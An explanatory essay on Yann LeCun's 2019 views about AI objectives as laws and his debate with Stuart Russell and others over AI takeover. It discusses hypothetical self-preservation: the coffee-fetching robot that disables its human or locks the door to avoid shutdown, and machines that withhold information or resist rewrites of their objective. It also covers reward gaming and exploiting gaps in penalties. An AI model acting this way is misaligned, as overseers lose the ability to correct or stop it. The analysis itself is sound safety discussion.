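# Yann LeCun's 2019 interview with Lex Fridman: AI objectives, laws and the fear of takeover

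## The interview and the machine LeCun had in mind

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which large networks of simple units learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In August 2019 he was a vice president and chief AI scientist at Facebook and a professor at New York University. He had become known for his work on convolutional neural networks, which look for the same small patterns across an image. By the mid-1990s NCR, then a subsidiary of AT&T, was selling machines that used them to read cheques. In March 2019 Facebook announced in *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* (2019) that the three men would share computing's highest prize.

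Lex Fridman, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long conversations with researchers, in 2018. Episode 36, *Yann LeCun*, runs for 76 minutes and was recorded at FAIR, Facebook's AI research laboratory, in a room full of pictures from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Fridman begins with HAL, the film's murderous computer, and LeCun replies by comparing the objectives of machines to human laws. They also discuss why deep learning works when the old textbooks implied it shouldn't, why most computer scientists gave up on neural networks in the 1990s, self-driving cars, and a patent on convolutional networks, including LeCun's five years of hoping its owner wouldn't notice it. Much of the technical discussion returns to the problem of how a machine could learn how the world works.

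The interview came out on 31 August 2019, according to Metacast's *Yann LeCun* (2019). On 26 September, LeCun and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. The article argued that people greatly overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover. LeCun shared it on Facebook, where Zador, Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi of IBM joined the debate under his post.

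In the August interview with Fridman, LeCun gave a fairly detailed sketch of the kind of machine he expected to build one day. His later arguments about danger are about that machine, but the September argument does not appear in the interview. Takeover, in the sense of AI systems gaining control over humanity against its will, never comes up.

### Objectives and missing words

An objective function is a formula that scores outcomes. Engineers build or train a machine to maximize the score, or to minimize it when the formula counts costs. LeCun mostly thinks in terms of costs. His example is reaching for an object or walking out of a door. The cost rises with each collision and with the effort you spend, so a good sequence of movements keeps the total low.

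In 2019, LeCun told Fridman that "the only thing I'm interested in at the moment" was self-supervised learning, in which a model's objective is to predict hidden or future parts of its own input without any labels from people. His example was BERT, a language model from Google. Engineers take a window of a dozen words from a text, remove 15% of them, and train the model to predict the missing ones. They use the same learning algorithms as they do with hand-labelled examples, but nobody has to write labels because the removed words are the answers.

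LeCun argued that this works well for language because a computer can easily represent its uncertainty about a word. The lexicon has perhaps 100,000 words, and for each gap the model outputs one number per word. Each number is between zero and one and gives the probability of that word, and together they add up to one. If "dog" and "cat" would both fit, both can get a high probability.

Video lacks this convenience. LeCun used himself as the example: he was holding his head fairly still, but he might turn it left or right at any moment. A model that must predict a single next image and minimise squared error will average these possibilities, which makes its prediction useless. Suppose one pixel will be black if he turns left and white if he turns right, with even odds. If black is 0 and white is 1, a prediction *p* has an expected squared error of ½*p*² + ½(1 − *p*)², which is smallest at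 *p* = ½. The model therefore predicts grey, even though the pixel will be either black or white. Across all the pixels, this produces a blurry average of the positions his head might take.

Blur matters because LeCun wanted to use these predictions for planning. If you have a perfect model of the world, you can run it with a series of possible actions and see what happens. He said this is already easy in a deterministic game, where a network given a few frames and the player's next move can generate the frames that follow. The real world is harder to predict, and "you can't do planning with blurry predictions."

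He still holds this view, though he has changed his account of what the machine should predict. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with Google's James Manyika, LeCun admits that the success of self-supervised learning on text surprised him. He had spent at least ten years trying to get machines to understand the world by predicting video, and he had not expected such a simple form of prediction to work so well on words. He maintains that nobody knows how to write down a useful probability distribution over all possible video frames. His current work instead has the machine predict an abstract summary of what comes next, leaving out the unpredictable details. His surprise about text bears on how far prediction from text alone can go, because in 2019 he was confident that it would not be enough. He told Fridman that BERT had a "shallow understanding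 of text" and that a machine would need some richer perception of the world to acquire common sense.

### The cost of trial and error

The other popular way to train a machine in 2019 was reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. In its "model-free" form, the system does not predict what an action will lead to. LeCun thought this was far too slow. He said the best such methods needed about 80 hours of training to play an Atari game as well as a person can after about 15 minutes. AlphaStar, built by Oriol Vinyals and his team at DeepMind to play the strategy game StarCraft, needed the equivalent of 200 years of play against itself to get past human level on a single map with a single type of player.

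Making 200 years of mistakes is tolerable in a game but not in a car. LeCun said a car trained this way would have to drive for millions of hours, kill thousands of pedestrians and run off cliffs many times "before it figures out that it's a bad idea." After that it would still have to work out how to avoid the cliff. Most people learn to drive in 20 or 30 hours without an accident.

The comparison somewhat favors people, because someone who picks up an Atari game in 15 minutes has already spent years learning to see, and learning that things fall and that solid objects block each other. LeCun's point is that nearly all the learning happens in infancy, before the driving lesson, and that most of it comes from watching. He cited a chart by Emmanuel Dupoux, a cognitive scientist who worked with FAIR in Paris, of the age at which babies learn different concepts. They can tell animate from inanimate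 objects at two or three months and can judge at around four months whether an object will stay put or fall. They don't grasp that unsupported objects fall in general until eight or nine months. An eight-month-old who throws every toy off the high chair and watches it drop is testing whether objects always fall.

The baby ends up with what LeCun calls a world model, a component that takes the current state of the world and a proposed action and predicts the next state. It has to allow for several possible outcomes. He acknowledged that nobody knew how to represent all the possibilities for something as complicated as a visual scene, and he expected to settle for "something weaker."

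LeCun presented this as an argument about efficiency, but it is also an argument about safety. A machine that learns only from consequences has to cause harm to learn about it, while one with a good world model can foresee the cliff and steer away. LeCun said that such a model lets human drivers "not do stupid things." But a machine can use foresight to pursue any objective, just as a driver who wanted to go over the cliff could use the same model to do so.

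### Four parts, and three ways to be stupid

About 65 minutes in, Fridman asks what it would take to build the AI companion from the film *Her*, and LeCun describes the architecture of an "intelligent autonomous system." He borrows from the brain. The sketch has four parts:

1. A hardwired calculator of contentment. In people, LeCun places this in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. It computes how content or discontented you are right now, and your whole behaviour serves to raise contentment.
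2. A predictor of that contentment, which estimates what the calculator will report in a situation that hasn't happened yet.
3. A world model, which predicts the situation that an action will produce.
4. A module that searches for the best course of action, given the other parts. LeCun suggests calling it a policy network.

Suppose you are standing next to a fire and the action module proposes putting your hand in it. The world model predicts a burn, and the contentment predictor gives that future a very bad score. The module then tries another action, so you avoid the burn without having to feel the pain first. Control engineers have long used the same procedure, called model predictive control. If *s* is the state of the world, *a* an action, *f* the world model and *C* the predicted discontentment, then each predicted state is *s*(*t*+1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), *a*(*t*)), and the machine searches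 for the sequence of actions that minimizes the sum of *C* over those steps.

LeCun says this design would even produce some emotions. Fear, he says later in the conversation, arises when the predictor gives some chance of a very bad outcome. It depends on uncertainty, because people who are certain that something bad is coming tend to give up.

LeCun's agent uses its objective every time it acts, whereas BERT's objective is used only during training, and the finished model just fills in gaps. The agent can also come up with a course of action that nobody trained it to take. This is what LeCun means by an autonomous machine. None existed in 2019, and early in the interview he called the question of how to design such a machine's objective "a little too abstract" for the present.

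But he did say where the question would sit. An agent like this can be stupid in three different ways, he told Fridman. Its model of the world can be wrong. Its objective can be out of line "with what you actually want to achieve," which in a human being would make a psychopath. Or the model and the objective can both be fine while the agent is unable to find a course of action that satisfies the objective. (Some people in charge of big countries, he added, get all three wrong.)

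The misaligned objective in that list is what AI researchers call value misalignment, a gap between the objective a machine pursues and what people want from it. LeCun had used the phrase about HAL an hour earlier. So he treated misalignment as one of the things that can go wrong in a machine's design, alongside a bad world model and a weak planner, rather than dismissing it as science fiction or somebody else's problem. Presumably he expected engineers to fix it as they would the other two.

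It is less clear whether a misaligned objective should count as stupidity. A machine with a poor world model or a weak planner fails at what it tries to do, whereas a machine with a misaligned objective but an excellent world model and planner succeeds at the wrong thing. Improving the world model and planner makes this problem worse, and the word "stupid" rather blurs the difference. The psychopath example illustrates this, because a psychopath may be getting exactly what he wants at other people's expense.

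The sketch also has two places where the fault could arise. The designers might build a contentment calculator that measures the wrong thing. Even if the calculator is sound, the predictor might misjudge its future output, so that the machine plans towards outcomes that turn out worse than predicted. LeCun doesn't separate these problems in the interview, though the first seems to call for a new objective and the second for more learning.

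### An unknown number of mountains

LeCun usually compares the obstacles to human-level intelligence to a range of mountains. Researchers can see the first one, "but we don't know if there are 50 mountains behind it or not." The first was self-supervised learning, getting machines to build world models by observation as babies do, and he was working on it. He thought earlier generations had been overconfident because they, too, could see only the first mountain. In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program that they called the General Problem Solver, but it was useless in practice because the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially for most interesting problems. LeCun also advised against believing any startup that claimed to have the secret of human-level intelligence.

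LeCun used the image of mountains to caution optimists, and it does that well. But if nobody can see past the first peak, there could be 50 more or just two, so the image gives no grounds for confidence that the remaining climb is long.

LeCun also objected to the term "artificial general intelligence" because it implies that human intelligence is general, which he thinks is false. He gave the example of a surgeon who cuts the roughly one million fibres of an infant's optic nerve and reconnects them in a random order. All the information would still reach the brain, but the child would never learn to see properly. Evolution has wired neurons in the visual cortex mostly to their neighbours, so they depend on signals from nearby points in the world arriving at nearby places in the brain.

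He then counted the possible rules for recognising something. If each fibre is either on or off, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different patterns. A rule must answer yes or no to each pattern, so the number of possible rules is 2 raised to the power of 2^1,000,000. (Both machine-made transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun* give 2^1,000,000 for the rules too, but that is only the number of patterns.) The visual cortex can compute a vanishingly small fraction of these rules. LeCun thinks people feel their intelligence is general because they can't imagine the tasks they can't do.

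Fridman wasn't quite persuaded, and replied that the brain still seems impressively able to adapt. The two claims are compatible. LeCun's arithmetic shows that no brain or finite machine can handle every conceivable task, but it doesn't settle whether machines can match people at the tasks people care about. LeCun has never denied that they can. In 2026 he told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and in the same conversation he again called human intelligence "very specialized." He objects to the word "general" and prefers "human-level."

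Fridman asked LeCun what single question he would put to the first such machine. LeCun said it would probably be about as smart as a four-year-old, and that he would ask it what causes the wind. Small children often say that trees make the wind by moving their branches. He thought this answer would be a promising sign from a machine, provided it could understand the real explanation when someone gave it.

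## Designing objectives as a form of lawmaking

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL 9000 runs the spacecraft and sets out to kill the astronauts because it believes they will interfere with the mission. Fridman opened by asking LeCun whether HAL was flawed, evil, or doing the right thing. LeCun instead called HAL an example of value misalignment, in which someone gives a machine an objective without a constraint such as "don't kill people," and the machine, if it has enough power, does stupid or damaging things to reach that objective.

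In the same answer, LeCun said that people left to themselves would do some bad things, so societies use laws and education to correct their objective functions. A legal code lists what you can and can't do and sets a penalty: "If you do it, you pay that much." LeCun considered this an objective function, and he enjoyed the fact that lawyers already call it a code. He rejected the idea that aligning objectives with the common good is a new problem, because people have been writing laws for millennia. He expected the science of lawmaking and computer science to come together eventually.

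LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2019 that designing objectives for people is "something that we know how to do." A month later, arguing with Stuart Russell on Facebook, he wrote that humanity had struggled with it for millennia. Both statements are fair, since laws restrain most people most of the time but legislatures are still amending them. That long record of amendment is reassuring only if people can survive their early mistakes with machines.

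### Oaths, secrets and rules worth breaking

LeCun didn't think rigid rules would be enough. He said society already uses systems of rules to make many decisions for people, but some of those rules have bad side effects, so people have to be able to break a rule when it obviously shouldn't apply.

Fridman asked LeCun what he would improve in a "HAL 10,000." LeCun said he wouldn't ask it to keep secrets and tell lies, because that was what broke HAL in the end. In his account of the plot, one part of HAL's memory contains information about a secret discovery on the Moon and another part doesn't, and HAL starts to question the purpose of the mission. This differs from his first diagnosis, that HAL lacked a constraint. Engineers can add a missing constraint, but if a machine's orders already conflict, it's not obvious that another order would help.

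When Fridman asked whether a machine should ever withhold facts from its operators, LeCun proposed hardwiring a few rules into the machine, something like the Hippocratic oath that doctors take. He rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics as impractical, without saying why. Those laws require a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order.

The oath is hard to reconcile with the flexibility he had just asked for. A hardwired rule applies even when it obviously shouldn't. If the machine may break the rule in obvious cases, the rule's reliability depends on how well the machine judges which cases are obvious.

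### A fine on paper and a fine in the machine

Economists have long studied law as a list of prices. Gary Becker published the best-known version in a 1968 essay. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of that essay, he assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

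In an invented example, an agent gains 100 by breaking a rule, and the fine is 1,000. If the chance of being caught is *p* and the agent keeps its gain either way, breaking the rule is worth 100 − 1,000*p* on average, so the agent breaks the rule when *p* is below 10% and obeys when it is above. At 5%, it expects to lose 50 in fines and comes out 50 ahead. At 20%, it expects to lose 200, which is 100 more than it gains.

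Catching offenders costs money, so Becker asked how many offences a society should permit. A sensible legal system tolerates some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much. Tolerating some violations may be acceptable for parking, but it's a poor standard for a computer that controls a crew's air supply.

A penalty inside the machine's own objective has an advantage over human law, because the machine can't escape it by avoiding detection. The machine counts the penalty whenever it considers the act. If the act would gain it 100, a certain penalty of 1,000 would stop it, and so would a penalty of 101.

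However, the penalty applies only to harms that the cost term covers. Suppose it covers 95 out of 100 ways of doing the forbidden thing. A machine that searches for the lowest-cost plan will tend to find one of the other five, where the penalty is always zero, so the term won't deter it as a 95% chance of being caught would easily deter the agent in the example. The size of the penalty matters too. If the gain were 5,000, the machine would go ahead even if a penalty of 1,000 were certain. LeCun's description of law covers both prohibitions and penalties that an agent may accept in return for a gain, and a designer has to decide which of the two a given rule is.

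### Corporations as the test case

LeCun developed the comparison in the September argument on Facebook, which a contributor to the forum LessWrong copied out as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). He wrote that laws add "extrinsic" terms to people's objectives. These terms produce instrumental goals, which people pursue only to reach another goal, such as not stealing in order to stay out of prison. LeCun expected machines to be "much, much easier" to control than people or organisations, because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly but nobody can rewrite a person's basic desires. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that a machine's handlers could teach it to behave without changing its code.

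He added that law already governs superhuman entities, namely corporations and governments. He admitted that this sometimes fails, and called these failures a much more immediate existential threat than AI.

Russell used corporations to argue the opposite. He said that the standard way of building AI assumes a fixed and known objective, and that people keep choosing the wrong one. One of his examples was social media software that maximises clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. To him, this showed the need for a way to change objectives quickly when problems surface.

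Russell thought the reply proved his point, because Facebook had dropped the objective for being wrong. The platform wasn't especially smart, but it was extremely powerful because it reached billions of people for hours a day. Its engineers had been able to reset the objective, but nobody could switch off the company that owned the platform, which was built to maximise profit.

Both men were right about Facebook. Capable engineers gave a powerful system a bad objective and later replaced it. The episode supports LeCun's claim that software is easy to edit, but it also shows that someone has to notice the problem and be willing to act. In this case, those people worked for a company that earned money from users' attention.

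The other example was fossil fuels. LeCun had written that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such." Russell asked who had designed climate change. People created corporations to make profits, and the fossil-fuel companies foresaw global warming five decades ago and ran a campaign that, in Russell's words, "outwitted the rest of the human race." This seems to me the harder case for the comparison with law, because the companies were influencing the process meant to correct them.

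Russell connected this to what economists call externalities, harms that the objective leaves out. Governments can measure pollution fairly easily and tax it, unless the polluter is too powerful. It's much harder to measure how far a system has manipulated people's preferences, which makes fines hard to set. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about their objective and leave alone the parts of the world whose value is unclear.

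LeCun called the Facebook story unremarkable. Societies always steer behaviour with imperfect incentives and correct them as problems emerge. He suggested that he and Russell might agree on the following:

- Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives.
- Objective functions therefore have to be updatable.
- People must update them whenever bad effects emerge.
- There should be an easy way to train the minor parts of an objective through simple interaction, much as parents educate children.

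He thought they disagreed about how likely people were to produce, by accident, a system with a bad objective that nobody could modify and enough power to threaten humanity. Yoshua Bengio answered that the danger grows gradually. Smarter agents find it easier to exploit gaps in their objectives, each gap does more damage, and people have less time to react. That is a good objection to relying on updates, which only help if there's time between noticing a fault and suffering its worst effects. (Whether a machine would let anyone edit its objective is a further question, and Russell's coffee-fetching robot was meant to raise it.)

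LeCun also suggested that if AI systems became clever enough to foil human attempts to set their objectives, people could build equally powerful systems to set them. He compared these to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where a generator produces images, for example, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio pointed out that such systems tend to be biased. If you freeze the discriminator and keep training the generator against it, the generator ends up producing one kind of output that happens to score well. The five unpenalised plans in the example above pose the same problem.

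### What the written rules leave out

A year before the debate, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield had made a similar comparison in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), but drew a less comfortable conclusion. They compared a machine's objective to a contract. An ideal contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify everything that matters. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

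Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that objectives for machines are incomplete for much the same reasons. They regard the resulting errors as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" rather than as occasional carelessness. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle around the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race.

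They do grant LeCun's main advantage, which is that a designer chooses the machine's interests, while human workers arrive with their own. But the designer only benefits if the objective she writes down matches the one she has in mind. If the two differ, she and the machine are working towards different things, and a capable machine that predicts she will rewrite its objective may have reason to withhold information from her.

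Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. After training, someone puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract pays only for carrying boxes would walk around it. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. She also knows that a court would read an obligation to take reasonable care into her contract.

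Human law relies on courts, customs and common sense as well as written rules. LeCun mentioned education and the desire for social acceptance, but a machine's list of penalties resembles only the written rules. Adding a rule about vases wouldn't be enough, because the right action depends on the circumstances. The boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need while nobody cares about the vase, or the vase might be sacred to those same patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that a robust solution will need machines that can consult norms outside their own objective, as the worker does.

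They also draw on economics to warn against simply strengthening the penalties that are easy to write. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, teachers spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure. A fixed salary can work better. Similarly, a strong reward for a self-driving car's speed may outweigh a weak and unreliable reward for being considerate to other drivers.

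Legal scholars have since taken the comparison more literally. AI agents will increasingly be able to do things at a computer that would be illegal if a person did them, so *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers should make agents obey human laws, including by refusing illegal orders from their own users. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this approach and describes obedience to law as a "lower bound" on good behaviour, to be combined with other methods.

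Much of their survey concerns questions that LeCun's comparison leaves out. An agent might act in one country, run on servers in a second and harm someone in a third, which makes it hard to tell which law applies. Many crimes depend on intent, and it's unclear what that means for a machine. Lawyers also disagree about whether to follow the wording of a rule or its purpose, the problem LeCun raised when he said that people must sometimes break rules. Kolt and colleagues value law mainly because, in a democracy, it comes from public and accountable institutions, whereas Facebook itself decided to change what its software maximised.

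### The cost module of 2022

In June 2022, LeCun published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper that turned the four-part agent he had sketched for Fridman into a fuller design. The part that matters here is the cost module, which gives each state of the world *s* a number for the agent's discomfort:

*C*(*s*) = *IC*(*s*) + *TC*(*s*)

*IC*, the intrinsic cost, is the hardwired calculator from the 2019 sketch. It covers conditions such as pain, a low battery and, in one of LeCun's examples, holding a dangerous tool. It can also include drives such as curiosity, or pleasure when people nearby are joyful. *TC*, the trainable cost or critic, is the sketch's predictor. The agent stores the states it passes through and the discomfort that followed. In the simplest version, it then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between *TC* in an earlier state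 and *IC* in a later one.

*Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), published a few months earlier by LeCun's employer, Meta AI, comes closest to the language of law. It lists the "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints", along with damage to the agent, among the things that raise intrinsic cost, so the penalty is built into the system and needs no outside enforcement.

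LeCun preferred specifying an objective to programming each behaviour, because an agent with an objective can adapt when conditions change. In his later design, each of the two costs is a weighted sum of smaller terms, and a module called the configurator sets the weights for each task. A kitchen robot, for instance, could give less weight to avoiding sharp tools while it slices bread. This provides some of the flexibility LeCun had asked for in 2019, but it also creates a weakness, because a hardwired term has no effect if the configurator sets its weight to zero.

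*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an early commentary on the design, identifies the configurator as the only means by which people could change the agent's motivations. LeCun mentions cost terms that would act as guardrails, meaning terms that rule out harmful behaviour, but he leaves them unspecified. (He named some in 2024.)

The paper also seems to conflict with what LeCun told Russell in 2019, that objectives must be updatable. In 2022 he wrote that the intrinsic cost must be "immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)," to stop the agent drifting towards bad behaviour. The critic is trainable, but if it only learns to predict the intrinsic cost, it will not correct a mistake in that cost. LeCun also allows the agent to watch expert teachers, infer what they are trying to achieve and add that to the critic. Handlers might teach the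 machine manners this way, but they still could not correct the hardwired part, which resembles a constitution with no amendment procedure.

### Who can write the intrinsic cost?

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give brain-like AI good motives, thinks nobody knows what to put in the hardwired part. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) objects to some of the drives LeCun suggests. A robot with an aversion to a low battery has a reason to make sure people can't stop it recharging, and a curious robot has a reason to escape people who give it dull work. Designers could remove hunger and pain, but Byrnes suspects that such a machine needs curiosity to learn at all. He adds that a useful goal like designing a better solar cell creates similar incentives.

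Byrnes's larger objection concerns the drives for kindness. LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses how an engineer would build them. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy, whether someone is praising the robot and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers combine the ratings into one score, train a network to predict it, freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

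Suppose the robot straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin, and in their delirium they thank it continually. Its score might be close to perfect. Byrnes doesn't claim that a robot would do exactly this, but he guesses that some failure of this kind is pretty likely, and he sees no strong reason to think it won't happen.

The frozen network must evaluate situations unlike any that people rated, and the critic must evaluate plans unlike any the agent has tried, so both will make mistakes. The planner makes this worse because it searches for the plan with the lowest estimated cost, even when that estimate is wrong. In another of his examples, a robot that gets a good score from films of happy people starts editing its own films and discovers a strange visual texture that scores better than any real person's happiness. LeCun's rule against modification would prevent people from closing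 this loophole, as a legislature could do with a flawed law.

Byrnes admits he is guessing at the implementation. One reader objected that in LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's abstract summary of a scene, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might ease the first problem without removing it, and would make the rating harder because people would have to rate summaries they can't easily read. The world model also keeps learning, so the meaning of its summaries could change while the intrinsic cost stays fixed.

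Another reader argued in May 2023 that a modified form of the design might be alignable. He proposed an "altruism controller" that would track how much of a plan's appeal comes from kind drives and how much from drives for things like power and resources. If the second kind were unusually dominant, the agent would have to think again at a higher level of planning. He also suggested treating "immutable" as "changing very slowly". Engineers would revise the intrinsic cost between versions of the machine, with caution and oversight, but the machine could never alter it. That would largely reconcile LeCun's positions of 2019 and 2022. He conceded that the controller could fail or that the robot might tamper with it, and he thought the approach depended on much science that didn't yet exist.

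LeCun's design may have one advantage that doesn't depend on getting the cost function right. The agent predicts the results of a plan before it acts, so people could in principle inspect those predictions and reject a plan that would end terribly. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* makes this case but adds that the world model must only predict. If engineers train all the parts together, the world model could take on some of the planning, and inspectors wouldn't know to look for it there.

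## Why LeCun thought a takeover unlikely

LeCun gave three independent reasons for not worrying about takeover. In the August interview, he said it was too early to ask how to design an autonomous machine's objective. In the September article, he and Zador argued that machines would have no drive to dominate. Commenting on the article on Facebook, he added that safeguards would be easy to build.

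### Too early to ask

Right after proposing a Hippocratic oath for machines, LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that such questions weren't really "worth asking today." He said existing machines were very specialised and didn't really satisfy an objective, because engineers had just trained them to do one thing. Fridman still thought the exercise useful because it could help people understand their own ethical codes.

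LeCun gave a fuller version of this argument in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He wrote that engineers train AI systems in advance to optimise an objective, and that the systems then carry out their task without regard to that objective, so they cannot spontaneously deviate from what they learned. He acknowledged that some machines found new strategies in games and simple simulations, but said they learned too inefficiently to be practical in the real world. In his view, people were "arguing about the sex of angels" until someone had at least the beginning of a design for an autonomous machine.

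LeCun was right about systems like BERT, which optimise nothing once their training ends and so have no reason to resist being switched off.

Trained habits can resemble a survival instinct. A system trained to play Pac-Man learns to dodge the ghosts because dying stops it from scoring, and it keeps dodging them after training without using the score. LeCun's argument implies that such a system won't invent new ways to survive, but it doesn't rule out those the system learned in training.

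Russell called the argument very weak. He was concerned about any system that optimises a fixed, known objective, and engineers don't need to know how a future system will get better at this to see that it would cause trouble. He proposed that engineers stop building AI this way.

Russell also claimed that the plan covers nearly all present-day AI, which is an overstatement if most systems stop optimising once training ends. But his reply succeeds on the larger question, because the machine LeCun hoped to build would optimise its objective every time it acted. The argument that it's too early to worry justifies postponing the problem only until such machines exist, which is why AI agents became so important in the later disputes. That argument also fits poorly with LeCun's confidence about safeguards, because if nobody knows what an autonomous machine will look like, it's hard to know that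 its guardrails will be easy to add.

### Intelligence without ambition

In their Scientific American article, LeCun and Zador define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. Intelligence doesn't supply the goal. Evolution gave animals theirs by hardwiring survival and reproduction into even the simplest nervous systems. Among humanity's often violent primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals dominate others and so reproduce. AI systems never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador see no reason for them to have a survival instinct or the urge to dominate that comes with it.

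LeCun and Zador take their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans are largely solitary, and the females don't seek dominance, though the males occasionally fight over females. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They still expect people to turn AI into weapons, and they can even imagine armies of superintelligent robots fighting a third world war, but under human command.

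LeCun's argument is a good answer to *The Terminator*, since intelligence alone won't make a machine crave power. But Elliot Olds, commenting on LeCun's post, described a danger that doesn't depend on such a craving. Suppose someone tells a capable AI to make as much money as possible on the stock market. The AI has a reason to avoid being switched off, which would stop it making money, and to seek power, which would help it make more. Survival and power are then instrumental goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made this argument in 2008. The general claim that agents with very different final goals will find the same intermediate goals useful is called instrumental convergence.

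LeCun had come close to the same argument in August, when he described HAL as a machine with an objective and no constraint against killing people, an account in which HAL needs no survival instinct. In the article, however, LeCun and Zador say HAL turns on the crew "in an act of self-preservation" and use it as an example of a science-fiction cliché.

On Facebook, LeCun replied that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones. Otherwise, he argued, orangutans would try to dominate each other. Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, later wrote that this conclusion was too strong. Orangutans show that some fairly intelligent minds don't seek power, but not why. Perhaps an orangutan's mind would behave differently if it were more capable, or perhaps engineers would find such a mind hard to reproduce in a machine.

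Turner had mocked the remark, but he conceded that a very good point was close to it. He argued that if some intelligent animals don't seek power, then it's possible to design agents of some intelligence that don't, and engineers will be trying to do so. He asked why we should expect their machines to turn out more like humans than like orangutans.

### The coffee robot

Russell reduced the danger to a toy Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy is to press the button, even though Russell hadn't given the robot hatred or a survival instinct. He called the result "a simple mathematical observation."

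If delivering the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the human switches the robot off first, the robot scores 0.99 on average by leaving the human alone and 1.00 by disabling the human. Nothing else counts towards the score, so even this tiny difference is enough to make the robot disable the human.

LeCun thought such behaviour was "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective." He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would certainly kill people but which nobody would be stupid enough to build. If the objective includes a penalty of 0.5 for disabling the human, doing so scores 0.50 and leaving the human alone scores 0.99, so the robot leaves the human alone. But if the robot can also lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch, it will, because the penalty doesn't cover doors and locking it still scores 1.00.

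This example partly supports what LeCun said about weak drives. The robot gains only 0.01 by protecting itself, so a penalty of 0.02 would deter it. But that gain grows with the chance of being switched off. If the human is 60% likely to press the switch, the robot scores 0.40 by leaving her alone and 0.50 by disabling her, even after the larger penalty. People are most likely to reach for the switch when a machine is misbehaving, so a penalty of this size fails when they need it most. Only a penalty above 1, the value of the coffee, would always deter the robot from disabling her.

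Zador questioned whether killing the human would be the robot's best option. Killing people is risky for a robot that isn't all-powerful, because they might retaliate. If an attack carries a 5% chance that someone destroys the robot before it delivers the coffee, the attack scores only 0.95. An all-powerful robot would have countless alternatives to killing, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. The force field would keep people from the switch even more effectively than a locked door. Zador's point about retaliation is stronger, but it holds only while people can fight back. Once the risk to the robot falls below 1%, attacking is again the better option.

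### Five safeguards

LeCun answered the coffee robot with five replies, which he later described as a list of "escalating solutions" in case the simple ones failed.

LeCun first argued that once a robot has brought your coffee, it has no reason left to stop you from turning it off. That's true, but the argument doesn't cover the time before the coffee arrives, or jobs that never finish, like making as much money as possible.

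He then said it would be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. Francesca Rossi agreed that a robot should understand that coffee isn't worth a life, but called value alignment a research challenge. Richard Mallah, another commenter, thought there were too many caveats to add each one to an objective, and that people had strong economic reasons to sell AI before making it safe enough.

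LeCun wanted a mechanism for adding new terms to the objective later, to cover harms that nobody foresaw. Such a mechanism only works if the machine leaves it alone, and the coffee robot shows why it might not. Suppose its owners plan to rewrite its objective so that it makes tea. Under its present objective, a future without coffee is worth 0, whether the robot has been rewritten or switched off, so it has the same reason to prevent both.

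LeCun also pointed out that physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and that its size and needs leave it open to attack. A virus, for example, can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. This argument is more reassuring about a kitchen robot than about software running on many computers at once.

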